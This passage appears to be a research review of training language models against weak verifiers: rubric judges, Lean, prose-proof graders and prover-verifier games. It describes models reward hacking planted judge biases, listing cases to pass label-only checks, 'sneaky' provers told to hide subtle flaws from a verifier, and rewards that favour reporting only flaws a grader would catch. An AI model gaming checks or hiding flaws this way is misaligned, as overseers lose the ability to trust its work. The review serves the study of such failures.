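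With the weak verifier, this share grew from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger one, it stayed between 15% and 28%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth under the weak verifier in medicine.

Training against the weak verifier helped at first. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200. It then fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the weak verifier's reward kept rising. With the stronger verifier, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

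The verifiers made three common kinds of error. One of the rubric items asks the answer to state that in pregnancy, plasma volume grows more than red cell mass and so dilutes the blood. A verifier might accept an answer that

- gives only part of this, such as the growth in plasma volume
- implies the point without stating it
- discusses blood changes in pregnancy more generally

Each kind made up roughly a third of the 53,447 errors. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. Combining several judges reduces biases peculiar to one judge but not those they share (*Judging the Judges*, 2026), so it may help less than hoped here.

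A widening gap between the training verifier's scores and a stronger judge's scores is a useful warning. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a judge that is always generous by the same amount can't make the gap widen. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a signal that needs no second judge. They had the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how much less likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the reference score's peak.

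A verifier that agrees more often with a reference judge can still be worse to train with. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model scored 0.45 on HealthBench after training with the inexpensive Gemma 4 26B and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. It scored only 0.37 with GPT-OSS-20B, even though that verifier agreed with the reference more often than Grok did. Very weak verifiers still did harm, and one small model's score fell well below its starting level. The reference judges used the same kind of rubrics as the training verifiers, so the results don't show what the rubrics missed.

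### Biases planted in a rubric judge

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge to see when a policy began to exploit the biases. They added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a strict format. They tested each feature on instruction following and on medical questions, and the policy exploited six of the eight combinations.

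The policy began exploiting the blessing phrases at step 68, the chosen words at steps 91 and 116, and self-praise only at steps 460 and 478. Early in training, self-praise was more common in poor answers than in good ones, while the words and blessings were about equally common in both. Learning to answer well may therefore have delayed self-praise. If so, features that accompany good answers, as length and lists often do, should spread early. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from six runs with one small policy.

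The strict format spread slowly once exploitation began. When explicitly asked for it, the policy produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

The planted biases also reduced the benefit of training. On HealthBench, the policy improved from 42.8 to 47.4 without a planted bias but fell to 36.1 with the bias toward self-praise. Some of the affected policies scored as well as before on a general chat benchmark, perhaps because that benchmark's judge rewards the same features.

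### What the rubric leaves out

A stronger verifier applies the rubric more accurately, but it can't supply missing criteria. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted points. A short answer covers six of them without errors. A long one covers eight but makes two false statements that no criterion addresses. A perfect verifier gives them 0.6 and 0.8, so training favours the long answer. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed this problem of omitted attributes.

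Mahmoud and colleagues found this pattern in the medical policy trained with the stronger verifier. Three frontier models acting as judges preferred this policy to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | After training |
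|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The judges had instructions to rate conciseness and to mark down long lists with several errors, which probably increased the original model's lead. The overall rating also fell much less on HealthBench questions, by 0.24. Still, all three judges found the same pattern, and the trained model's medical answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

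This may be because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for what an answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and clear formatting, and only 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the answers went from satisfying 27.6% of the first group of criteria to 42.5%, but satisfied a slightly smaller share of the second. As they covered more of the required content, they made more claims, including more false ones, although the proportion of false claims hardly changed.

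The overall rating fell less under the stronger verifier, by about 1 point instead of 2.3 in medicine and by 0.3 instead of 1.7 in science. To reduce the damage further, Mahmoud and colleagues suggest giving more weight to errors, adding criteria for specific faults or updating the rubric during training, but they have not tested these changes. Criteria for faults are harder to write than a list of the facts an answer should include, because an answer can mislead someone in almost endless ways.

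## Proofs: accepted, long and hard to read

Mathematical proofs can have a much stricter verifier than a rubric judge. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the theorem and its proof are both computer code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic. Barring a bug in the kernel, it accepts only valid proofs. But it accepts them regardless of length or readability, so proofs can become longer or less clear during training against Lean. Language models can also grade proofs written in ordinary prose, much as rubric judges grade medical answers. They can mark down a confusing or missing step, but they may accept an invalid proof that looks complete.

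### How long machine-found proofs are

Seed-Prover, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean proofs, wrote a 4,357-line proof for the first problem of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), it has 16 times as many characters as the same proof in prose. Some of the difference is unavoidable, because Lean requires details that a prose proof can skip.

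Gu and colleagues measured how far such proofs can shrink. They had a 7-billion-parameter language model propose shorter versions of proofs, then trained it on those that Lean accepted and that were at least 20% shorter. They then ran the model for eight rounds on proofs by another trained prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, continuing each time from the shortest valid version. The table shows the average proof length in Lean tokens, which are the words and symbols of the code, excluding comments.

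| Problem set | Original proofs | After deleting steps that do nothing | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (194 proofs) | 334 | 302 | 75 |
| PutnamBench (75 proofs) | 1,468 | 1,359 | 811 |

Deleting idle steps removed only 7 to 10% of the length. Most of the excess was in steps that contributed to the proof, but in a roundabout way. One proof of a problem from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. Longer proofs were harder to shorten, so the 811 may reflect the limits of the shortening model more than the difficulty of the theorems.

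### Where the length comes from

Gu and colleagues argue that provers learn to write correct but bloated proofs because the reward depends only on correctness. This is plausible, but the shortening experiments don't test it. A reward that ignores length makes proofs longer only if longer attempts pass more often, for example because a proof that tries several methods at each step is more likely to include one that works.

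Search could also produce long proofs without any training. A theorem usually has many more long proofs than short ones, so a prover that stops at the first valid proof will often stop at a long one. The model may also have written long proofs before reinforcement learning. Researchers could separate these causes by training the same prover with and without a reward for brevity and comparing its proofs of the same theorems before and after training.

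Another result suggests that Goedel-Prover-V2 tends to write long proofs, whatever the cause. When the shortening model produced an invalid proof, the researchers used Goedel-Prover-V2 to repair it. The repaired proofs were often longer than the originals, even though the prover had started from a shorter draft. After idle steps were removed, fewer than 5% of the repaired proofs were shorter than the best version the shortening model had already found.

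Lean accepts proofs regardless of length, which allows long ones through, but the evidence doesn't show whether training or search produces the length. Rewarding shorter proofs clearly works when the task is to shorten an existing proof. One version of the shortening model was trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded for the share of a proof's length it removed. It cut miniF2F proofs by 64% in one attempt, compared with 49% for the other version. The first version gained less from further attempts because its suggestions had become less varied.

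### Rules that only list the cases

A formal check can be exact and still test less than the developer wants. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a general rule that picks out those going east. Suppose train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The rule "A train goes east if it has a red car" fits both trains. "Train 0 goes east and train 1 goes west" also labels them correctly but isn't a general rule, and a verifier that checks only the labels accepts both answers.

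The researchers distinguished the two by renaming the objects. Train 0 becomes t1 and its car becomes c1, but the car is still red and the train still goes east. The rule about red cars still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names. An answer that passes with the original names but fails with the new ones counts as a shortcut. The test also catches lists written in the form of a general rule, such as a GPT-5 answer that named individual cars one after another.

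Each model attempted 1,000 tasks at four levels of difficulty. The table covers the 250 hardest. The last column is the sum of the first two, which is the share that would pass a check of results alone.

| Model | Found a rule | Listed cases | Would pass a results-only check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 7% | 30% |
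| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano would rank first under a results-only check, although it found a rule in only 3% of these tasks. Over all 1,000 tasks, it took 368 shortcuts, compared with 83 for GPT-5 mini at high effort and 4 for GPT-5. All the models together took about 40 shortcuts on the easier half of the tasks and about 460 on the harder half. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more rules but also took more shortcuts.

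Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic answer checks. The eight models they tested without such training took no shortcuts. But the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three Olmo models, whose training is public, also took none. The third, Olmo 3.1, had the same kind of training for longer and took 13. The link is therefore weaker than their conclusion suggests, though the results are consistent with the shortcut appearing only after enough training.

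Their training experiment is better evidence of cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the results-only check as its verifier and the other with the renaming check. They scored both copies with both checks, on a scale up to 10. In the run with the results-only check, the two scores rose together until about step 250 and then separated, ending about 3.5 points apart. In the run with the renaming check, the gap stayed near zero. There was only one run of each kind, but the verifier was the only difference between them.

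The renaming check can also miss rules that are little more than lists. For example, a rule could describe each eastbound train by its complete set of properties, such as the colour and length of every car. It would pass because renaming doesn't change those properties. Both checks would accept the rule, so the gap between the two scores would not reveal the problem.

### Graders that read prose

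Most mathematicians write proofs in prose, which Lean cannot check directly, and many theorems have no final answer to check instead. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, therefore trained a language model to grade written proofs and used it as the verifier for a second model that writes them. The grader gives 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw.

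The grader learned from proofs that mathematicians had marked. Its first reward was 1 minus the difference between its grade and theirs, so it could still earn a full reward by giving a bad proof the right grade for invented reasons. To prevent this, the researchers trained another model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the criticisms were real and justified the grade, and they multiplied the grader's reward by that model's score. The average score for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grades were no less accurate. Some of that rise is to be expected, because the meta-verifier's scores were both part of the reward and the measure of improvement.

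The policy has to write a proof and then assess it. If the output has the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

Here s is the grader's mark for the proof, s′ is the policy's mark for its own proof, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment. If the proof is fatally flawed, the policy can earn up to 0.24 by reporting the flaw but earns nothing by calling the proof perfect. If the proof has a minor gap, the policy can earn up to 0.62 by reporting the gap and up to 0.50 by calling the proof perfect.

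These incentives depend on the grader finding the gap. If the grader misses it and gives the proof a 1, a policy that claims the proof is perfect can earn the full 1.00, while one that reports the gap and gives itself 0.5 earns at most 0.88. The formula therefore rewards a policy for reporting only the flaws the grader would find, which is the same incentive that produces deceptive inflation.

To miss fewer flaws, the researchers kept retraining the grader on the policy's newest proofs. They graded each proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every reported problem by majority vote. A proof received the lowest grade it had been given if the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses behind that grade, and a 1 if it confirmed no reported problem. The researchers sent unclear cases to mathematicians or discarded them. In the last two rounds, this process replaced human marking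 entirely. Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. Still, if every analysis misses a flaw, the flawed proof enters the training data labelled as perfect.

The strongest evidence that the grader works comes from competitions. For each of the hardest problems, the policy wrote 64 proofs, the grader analysed each one 64 times, and the policy refined the best ones until one passed all 64 checks, for at most 16 rounds. This much selection gave the grader's errors many chances to affect which proofs were chosen. Yet when mathematicians marked the chosen proofs, they found five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad fully solved. They gave the proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition 118 points out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human contestant. The proofs of the fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and in the other proofs the policy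 had usually identified the real flaws itself. At this level, a pass from the grader was good evidence that a proof was correct. Research proofs are longer and draw on much more theory, so a grader has more places to miss an error.

These marks do not show how the writing changed. The grading scale deducts half a point for omitted details and nothing for excess length, which should favour fuller proofs. The model that wrote the first training proofs tended to be brief and make mistakes, so some extra length may be an improvement. To tell useful detail from padding, one would have to compare equally correct proofs from before and after training and count their skipped steps, hedges and repetitions.

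### The Riemann hypothesis: 17 million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines, with no paper to explain it.

The proof is correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

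- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis.
- The code compiles.
- The code proves exactly that statement.
- Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

Only the first of these needs human judgement, because a kernel can't check whether a formal statement expresses the intended one. Experts had already vetted this statement, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

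Mathematicians' understanding of the proof lagged far behind its acceptance. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last. Mathematicians wrote in the Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that nobody could reasonably claim to understand the document and that nobody could be fully certain it was correct. The certification addressed the doubt about correctness roughly three hours later.

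De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof must be something people can share and learn from. By that definition the code was not yet a proof, though the theorem is no less true. The disagreement is about which reference judgement to apply. Lean settles whether the hypothesis holds, but the critics want to know what mathematicians have gained.

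The opposite case, a proof that was readable but apparently flawed, appeared on the same day. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) recounts that Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

A written paper would not necessarily have made Alpöge's proof clear. In October, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation, as both a paper and Lean code. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Moshkovitz had to ask an AI model what one component of the proof was supposed to do, and the model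 combined claims from all over the paper to answer. A paper and its Lean code may not even contain the same argument, in which case checking the code gives no assurance about the paper. Torres cites an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result, on the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written one.

### Making it shorter and making it readable

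Volunteers first tried to trim the Riemann code. They found that the final argument took up only 6.6% of it (Jay, 2026, *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*). The rest was code for the tools that the argument needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting all the unused code would have saved at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

Rewriting the proof shortened it far more. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a new version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the new version proves identical statements and that all six kernels in the test accepted it. As with the much smaller proofs that Gu and colleagues shortened, little of the excess was unused code, and most of it disappeared only when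 someone looked for a more direct proof.

The rewriting shows how much unnecessary length a kernel will accept, but it is weak evidence about whether training causes that length. Alpöge had aimed for a valid proof and Sernau for a short one, and Claude helped with both. The widely repeated length of the prose version is even weaker evidence. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge, who had put it at more than 250,000 pages, later called the figure a joke and said he had set out to maximize the length. The real figure was about 60,000 pages.

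Sernau's team also posted a readable edition, with explanations and a guide to the files. It has about 300,000 lines of code, four times as many as the compact edition. A reward for short code would favour the compact edition, especially if the reward ignored comments, as Gu and colleagues' measure does. Brevity is therefore a poor measure of readability, even though both editions are far easier to handle than the original.

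Other mathematicians have worked to explain the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into 14 components, each linked to the Lean code, and summarizes it in three stages. Number theory gives an upper bound on certain sums over primes, analysis uses that bound to find a region where the Riemann zeta function has no zeros, and a symmetry of the function completes the proof. The last two stages use familiar methods, and the bound is the difficult part.

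Rubinstein's own guide stops at the same place. It is a 265-page working draft, dated 22 November and written with three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from the bound in the style of classical number theory, but it reduces the bound to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright. Readers still have to rely on the Lean code for those.

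## Prover-verifier games: training against a weak checker that learns

The proof checker Lean accepts any valid proof, however hard it is to read. A small language model used as a verifier may fail to follow a solution that skips steps or wanders, so rewarding a larger model for convincing it could make the larger model's solutions clearer. The same reward could teach the larger model to exploit the verifier's errors. Prover-verifier games are designed to prevent this by training a model to find those errors and then retraining the verifier on the solutions that fooled it.

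### From interactive proofs to a game

The idea comes from interactive proofs, which computer scientists have studied since the 1980s. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker, trusted verifier that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. A good verifier has two properties:

- Completeness: if the answer is yes, some prover can convince the verifier.
- Soundness: if the answer is no, no prover can.

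In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used neural networks for both the prover and the verifier. They rewarded the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, whether or not yes was correct.

In one of their tasks, each picture is a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares containing one plus sign, and the question is whether the plus is a certain colour. The verifier can process only part of the grid, so it needs the prover to send it a location to check. After training, the prover sent the location of the plus when the answer was yes. When the answer was no, it sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected that patch.

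A verifier could reach high accuracy during training without learning to check, because the prover's messages might accidentally reveal the true answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and kept optimizing the prover, or the messages themselves, to make it accept. The frozen verifier still accepted every true claim and at most about 1% of the false ones. In the same test, a verifier trained with a prover that had always worked toward the correct answer accepted every false claim. Both verifiers had learned from known answers, so the comparison isolates the effect of training against an adversary, though it covers only soundness and only very small tasks.

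The order in which the players commit to their strategies also matters. If the prover commits first, its best choice is to send messages that carry no information, because the verifier would use any information to say no when the answer is no. If the verifier sees the question before choosing its strategy, it can pick the strategy that answers that one question correctly and ignore the prover. The game works when the verifier first commits to a rule for all questions and the prover then responds. For this order, and assuming a perfect verifier is available, Anil and colleagues prove that the verifier is complete and sound exactly when the game is in equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy.

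### Helpful and sneaky solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, applied the game to language models. Their prover writes step-by-step solutions to school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing each solution is. They wanted to know whether training for checkability by a particular verifier also improves legibility, meaning how easily a person can tell whether a solution is correct.

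For written solutions, the two properties of a checkable system become:

- Completeness: on every problem, the prover's solution is correct and the verifier gives it the top score of 1.
- Soundness: the verifier gives 0 to every incorrect solution that any prover from the same model family could write.

No real network meets these conditions exactly, so the researchers measured how close theirs came.

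One large model is instructed to play either a helpful or a sneaky role. It earns reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. In the sneaky role, the model is told to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, supposedly as a study aid, and not to point it out.

In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It trains on equal numbers of each, which the researchers label by comparing final answers with the known ones. In the first round, these solutions come from the untrained prover. Later rounds add solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. The prover then trains by reinforcement learning against the new verifier, which stays fixed until the round ends. Both models restart from their original weights every round, so only the growing mix of solutions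 carries over.

For a correct solution z₊ and an incorrect solution z₋ to the same problem, the verifier's loss is

loss = −log σ(V(z₊) − V(z₋)) + λ × V²

Here V is the verifier's score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). Without the last term, which keeps scores near zero, the loss is 0.13 if the correct solution scores 2 points higher than the incorrect one and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower.

To calculate the prover's reward, the researchers take several solutions that the prover wrote for the same problem in the same role, and subtract their average score from each solution's score. The table shows the reward for a solution that scores 0.8 above the average and for one that scores below it.

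| Solution | 0.8 above average | Below average |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful and correct | 0.8 | −1 |
| Helpful but incorrect | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky and incorrect | 0.8 | −1 |
| Sneaky but correct | −0.8 | −1 |

Training in the sneaky role makes the prover produce more flawed solutions that the verifier accepts. The next verifier then trains on these solutions, labeled as incorrect. If it learns to reject them, these flaws will get through less often.

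### A theorem about perfect players

Kirchner and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized version of the game where the verifier commits first, the verifier and the helpful prover are complete and sound exactly when they are part of an equilibrium. They assume that the verifier's loss is its average error over helpful and sneaky solutions, weighted equally. They also assume that a prover always earns more for a solution that fits its role than for one that doesn't, and that among solutions that fit, a higher score earns more.

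The argument for soundness is that if the verifier gave some incorrect solution a score above 0, the sneaky prover would gain by writing it. The verifier would then have a loss that a better verifier could avoid, so the game could not be at equilibrium.

The theorem assumes that the prover can be any function from problems to solutions and that both players find their best strategies. The proof also takes the verifier's loss at equilibrium to be zero, which requires a verifier that can mark every solution correctly. The theorem doesn't address the main practical question, which is whether a small model can come close to that.

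The reward used in practice also breaks one of the theorem's conditions. A correct helpful solution with a below-average score earns −1, which is less than the −0.8 for an incorrect one with a high score. The researchers tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave the verifier's score to solutions that fit their role and −2 to all others, but training went worse. Under that reward, the two roles quickly developed styles so different that a very small classifier could tell them apart. A verifier can then score solutions by style without learning to find mistakes. With the reward in the table, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

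### What people could judge in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the prover on correctness alone, with an answer-matching program as the verifier. The prover became much more accurate, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

The researchers then asked 75 contractors to judge whether solutions were correct, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. They collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four contractors who did no better than guessing. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), a summary of the same work, reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimized solutions as on less optimized ones. People also took longer to judge the highly optimized solutions. Their accuracy fell most on problems that the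 model could not reliably solve, where checking matters most.

Training with the game produced about half the accuracy gain of training on correctness alone. The other half is the legibility tax, the accuracy lost by training a model to be checkable as well as correct. People judged the final helpful prover's solutions about as well as they judged the starting model's.

The game therefore preserved legibility while accuracy rose, but it did not make solutions easier to judge than they were at the start. The size of the legibility tax is uncertain. Kirchner and colleagues point out that they required the prover to solve the problem and explain it in the same text. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* later proposed a separate translator model, which might reduce the tax. Kirchner and colleagues also could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when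 its solutions were less accurate but more legible. Comparing the two methods at equal accuracy would show more clearly what the game adds.

OpenAI illustrates the change in style with a problem in which Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. The starting model solves this in two short lines. After five rounds, the helpful prover restates each fact from the problem before using it and writes out each multiplication. The sneaky prover's errors also changed. In the first round, it multiplied 5 by 9 and got 36. In the third, it made Shawna five times as old as Aliya instead of three times, and every later step followed correctly from that mistake.

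### How weak the verifier should be

Kirchner and colleagues varied the size of the verifier, measured by the computing power used to pretrain it. Training went similarly when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. In one solution to the problem about Shawna's father, the prover repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "useful notations" and concluded that he had paid 385 dollars.

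Training against a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate solutions with poor legibility, and retraining the verifier did not make it harder to fool. One possible reason is that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier its own size. A strong verifier may also be able to follow solutions that people can't, which would put less pressure on the prover to be clear.

These results suggest that the verifier has to be weak, but not too weak. However, the researchers tuned the mixture of training data only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, and they say poor settings may explain the failures at both extremes. The human judgements for the equal-sized verifier also come from a pilot study that they call potentially flawed.

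### Rewarding only persuasion

The paper's control experiment is the most useful for understanding why the game works. In it, which Kirchner and colleagues call iterative Goodharting, the prover's only reward is the verifier's score. There are no helpful or sneaky roles, and a wrong solution gets the same reward as an equally convincing right one. This is ordinary training against a weak verifier, except that the researchers retrain the verifier after each round on correct and incorrect solutions from that round.

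Each round continued until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier usually delayed this collapse, and with some mid-sized verifiers, training eventually ran for 8,000 steps without one. The verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, the size used for the main results, improved less consistently, and in some later rounds the collapse came sooner than before. Retraining made the verifiers better at picking correct solutions from a balanced set, but not always harder for sneaky provers to fool.

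The collapse is strong evidence that a verifier does not reward clarity just because it is weak. A small model may need a clear solution to recognize correct reasoning, but a prover that isn't rewarded for being correct can get a high score in other ways.

The control did not clearly improve legibility either, since people's accuracy did not change significantly over the first three rounds. But this result comes from the same pilot study, in which ten people had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Practice could have improved their judgment of later solutions, or fatigue could have worsened it, and either could have hidden a real change. They also saw solutions from the end of each round, when the prover's accuracy had already collapsed.

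The human data therefore can't rule out that retraining alone improves legibility. A fairer test would have used solutions from before the collapse and shown people the rounds in random order, as the main study did.

### Which part of the game matters

Unlike ordinary training against a fixed weak verifier, the game uses known answers, an adversary and a verifier that the researchers retrain. The table shows which of these each training run included. The column on known answers covers only the prover's reward, because every verifier model in the study learned from solutions labelled with known answers.

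| Training run | Known answers in prover's reward | Sneaky role | Retrained verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Yes | No | No | Accurate but hard to judge |
| Persuasion only, first round | No | No | No | Accuracy below 20% |
| Persuasion only, later rounds | No | No | Yes | Collapse usually later, no clear gain in legibility |
| Full game | Yes | Yes | Yes | Half the accuracy gain, legibility kept |

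The experiments come closest to isolating the effect of retraining the verifier. Both models restart each round, so differences between rounds come mainly from the verifier's new training data. In the full game, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. However, the rounds varied in length, which makes the comparison imperfect, and some of the new data came from the sneaky role, so the improvement reflects both retraining and the adversary.

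Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied retraining without an adversary, which gives some idea of what retraining does alone. They trained a small language model against a reward model for four rounds. After each round, they retrained the reward model on new answers labelled by a larger "gold" reward model. The gap between the two reward models' scores narrowed, but progress slowed after three rounds and some overoptimization remained after four. Keeping all the earlier data and restarting the policy each round worked best, much as in the game. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier overoptimization. This supports retraining as a defence against reward hacking, but the study did not measure legibility.

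The effect of the adversary is less clear. The grid experiment by Anil and colleagues isolates it, but only for the verifier's soundness. In the study by Kirchner and colleagues, the persuasion-only control drops both the sneaky role and the reward for correctness, so it can't show which mattered. A further run could separate them by keeping only the helpful role, rewarding solutions that are both correct and convincing, and retraining the verifier each round. If people judged its solutions as accurately as those from the full game, the sneaky role would be unnecessary for legibility.

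All of the experiments used known answers, even the persuasion-only control, which used them to retrain the verifier. The results therefore don't show whether the game would work where nobody can label enough solutions, and Kirchner and colleagues expect it to be less useful there.

### When the verifier can make mistakes

The equilibrium theorems above assume a perfect verifier is available. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) examine verifiers that sometimes make mistakes. They call a proof system valid if its worst-case chances of rejecting a true claim and of accepting a false one add up to less than 1. They argue that when errors are allowed, the equilibria of the game Anil and colleagues introduced no longer match the valid systems.

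In one of their examples, a verifier accepts every true claim and accepts false claims at most five eighths of the time. This system is valid but not in equilibrium, because the prover can get its claims accepted more often by changing its strategy. An equilibrium can also be invalid, because the game uses average losses while a valid system must work on every problem. A verifier can do well on average by handling common problems correctly and neglecting a rare one.

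Hammond and Adam-Day restore the match by using worst-case losses and letting the verifier ask questions. But worst-case losses are hard to minimize with a limited set of examples, and their experiments did not use the more advanced training methods their theory suggests.

Allowing only one message also limits what a prover can prove. If the verifier must never accept a false claim, the method covers only problems in the class NP, where a yes answer has a short proof that is quick to check, such as a completed sudoku. If the verifier can ask questions and a small chance of error is acceptable, the method extends to PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger.

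In one of their experiments, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of points had the same structure. A simple way to check is to choose a point in one network and ask the prover for its counterpart in the other. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to recognize almost all pairs of matching networks. Accuracy did not improve in the one-message game, where this method is impossible, or in the games with two provers, where it is harder to learn.

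In a more realistic test, GPT-4o was the prover and GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which judged whether Python programs worked correctly. The games with questions improved accuracy by about 11% over a verifier trained alone. Some of this advantage may come from a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone also became much more accurate when the researchers replaced some of its guesses with correct verdicts during training.

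A game can also have a good equilibrium that training fails to reach. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested a related game in which a prover breaks a claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. With a 1-billion-parameter model in both roles, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. However, the prover had hardly changed after at most 20 updates, so the result shows that training can fail to get started but is only weak evidence of where a longer run would end.

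### From small models to people

Kirchner and colleagues hope that training against small models will help people check AI systems more capable than themselves. They were surprised that the benefit carried over to people at all. Their human study provides direct evidence of this for school mathematics, but expecting it in other areas depends on several assumptions.

The argument assumes that the game makes solutions checkable by the small verifier. Soundness is a claim about every possible prover in the model family, but an experiment can test only a few. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. After the first round, none of them managed within 8,000 steps to fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three attacks kept working until the fifth round. The verifiers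 clearly became harder to fool, but a longer or different attack might still succeed.

It also assumes that the verifier responds to the reasoning in a solution. The verifier could instead learn the style of the helpful role, as seems to have happened with the reward closer to the theory. This is less likely in the main experiment, where the two roles' styles became hard for the small classifier to tell apart, though it would miss any difference too subtle for it to learn.

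Small models and people must also find the same things difficult. In the fourth round, the verifier gave a high score to a sneaky solution containing the claim that November has 11 days, an error most people would notice immediately. Conversely, a check that is easy for a program may be hard for a person, as Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*.

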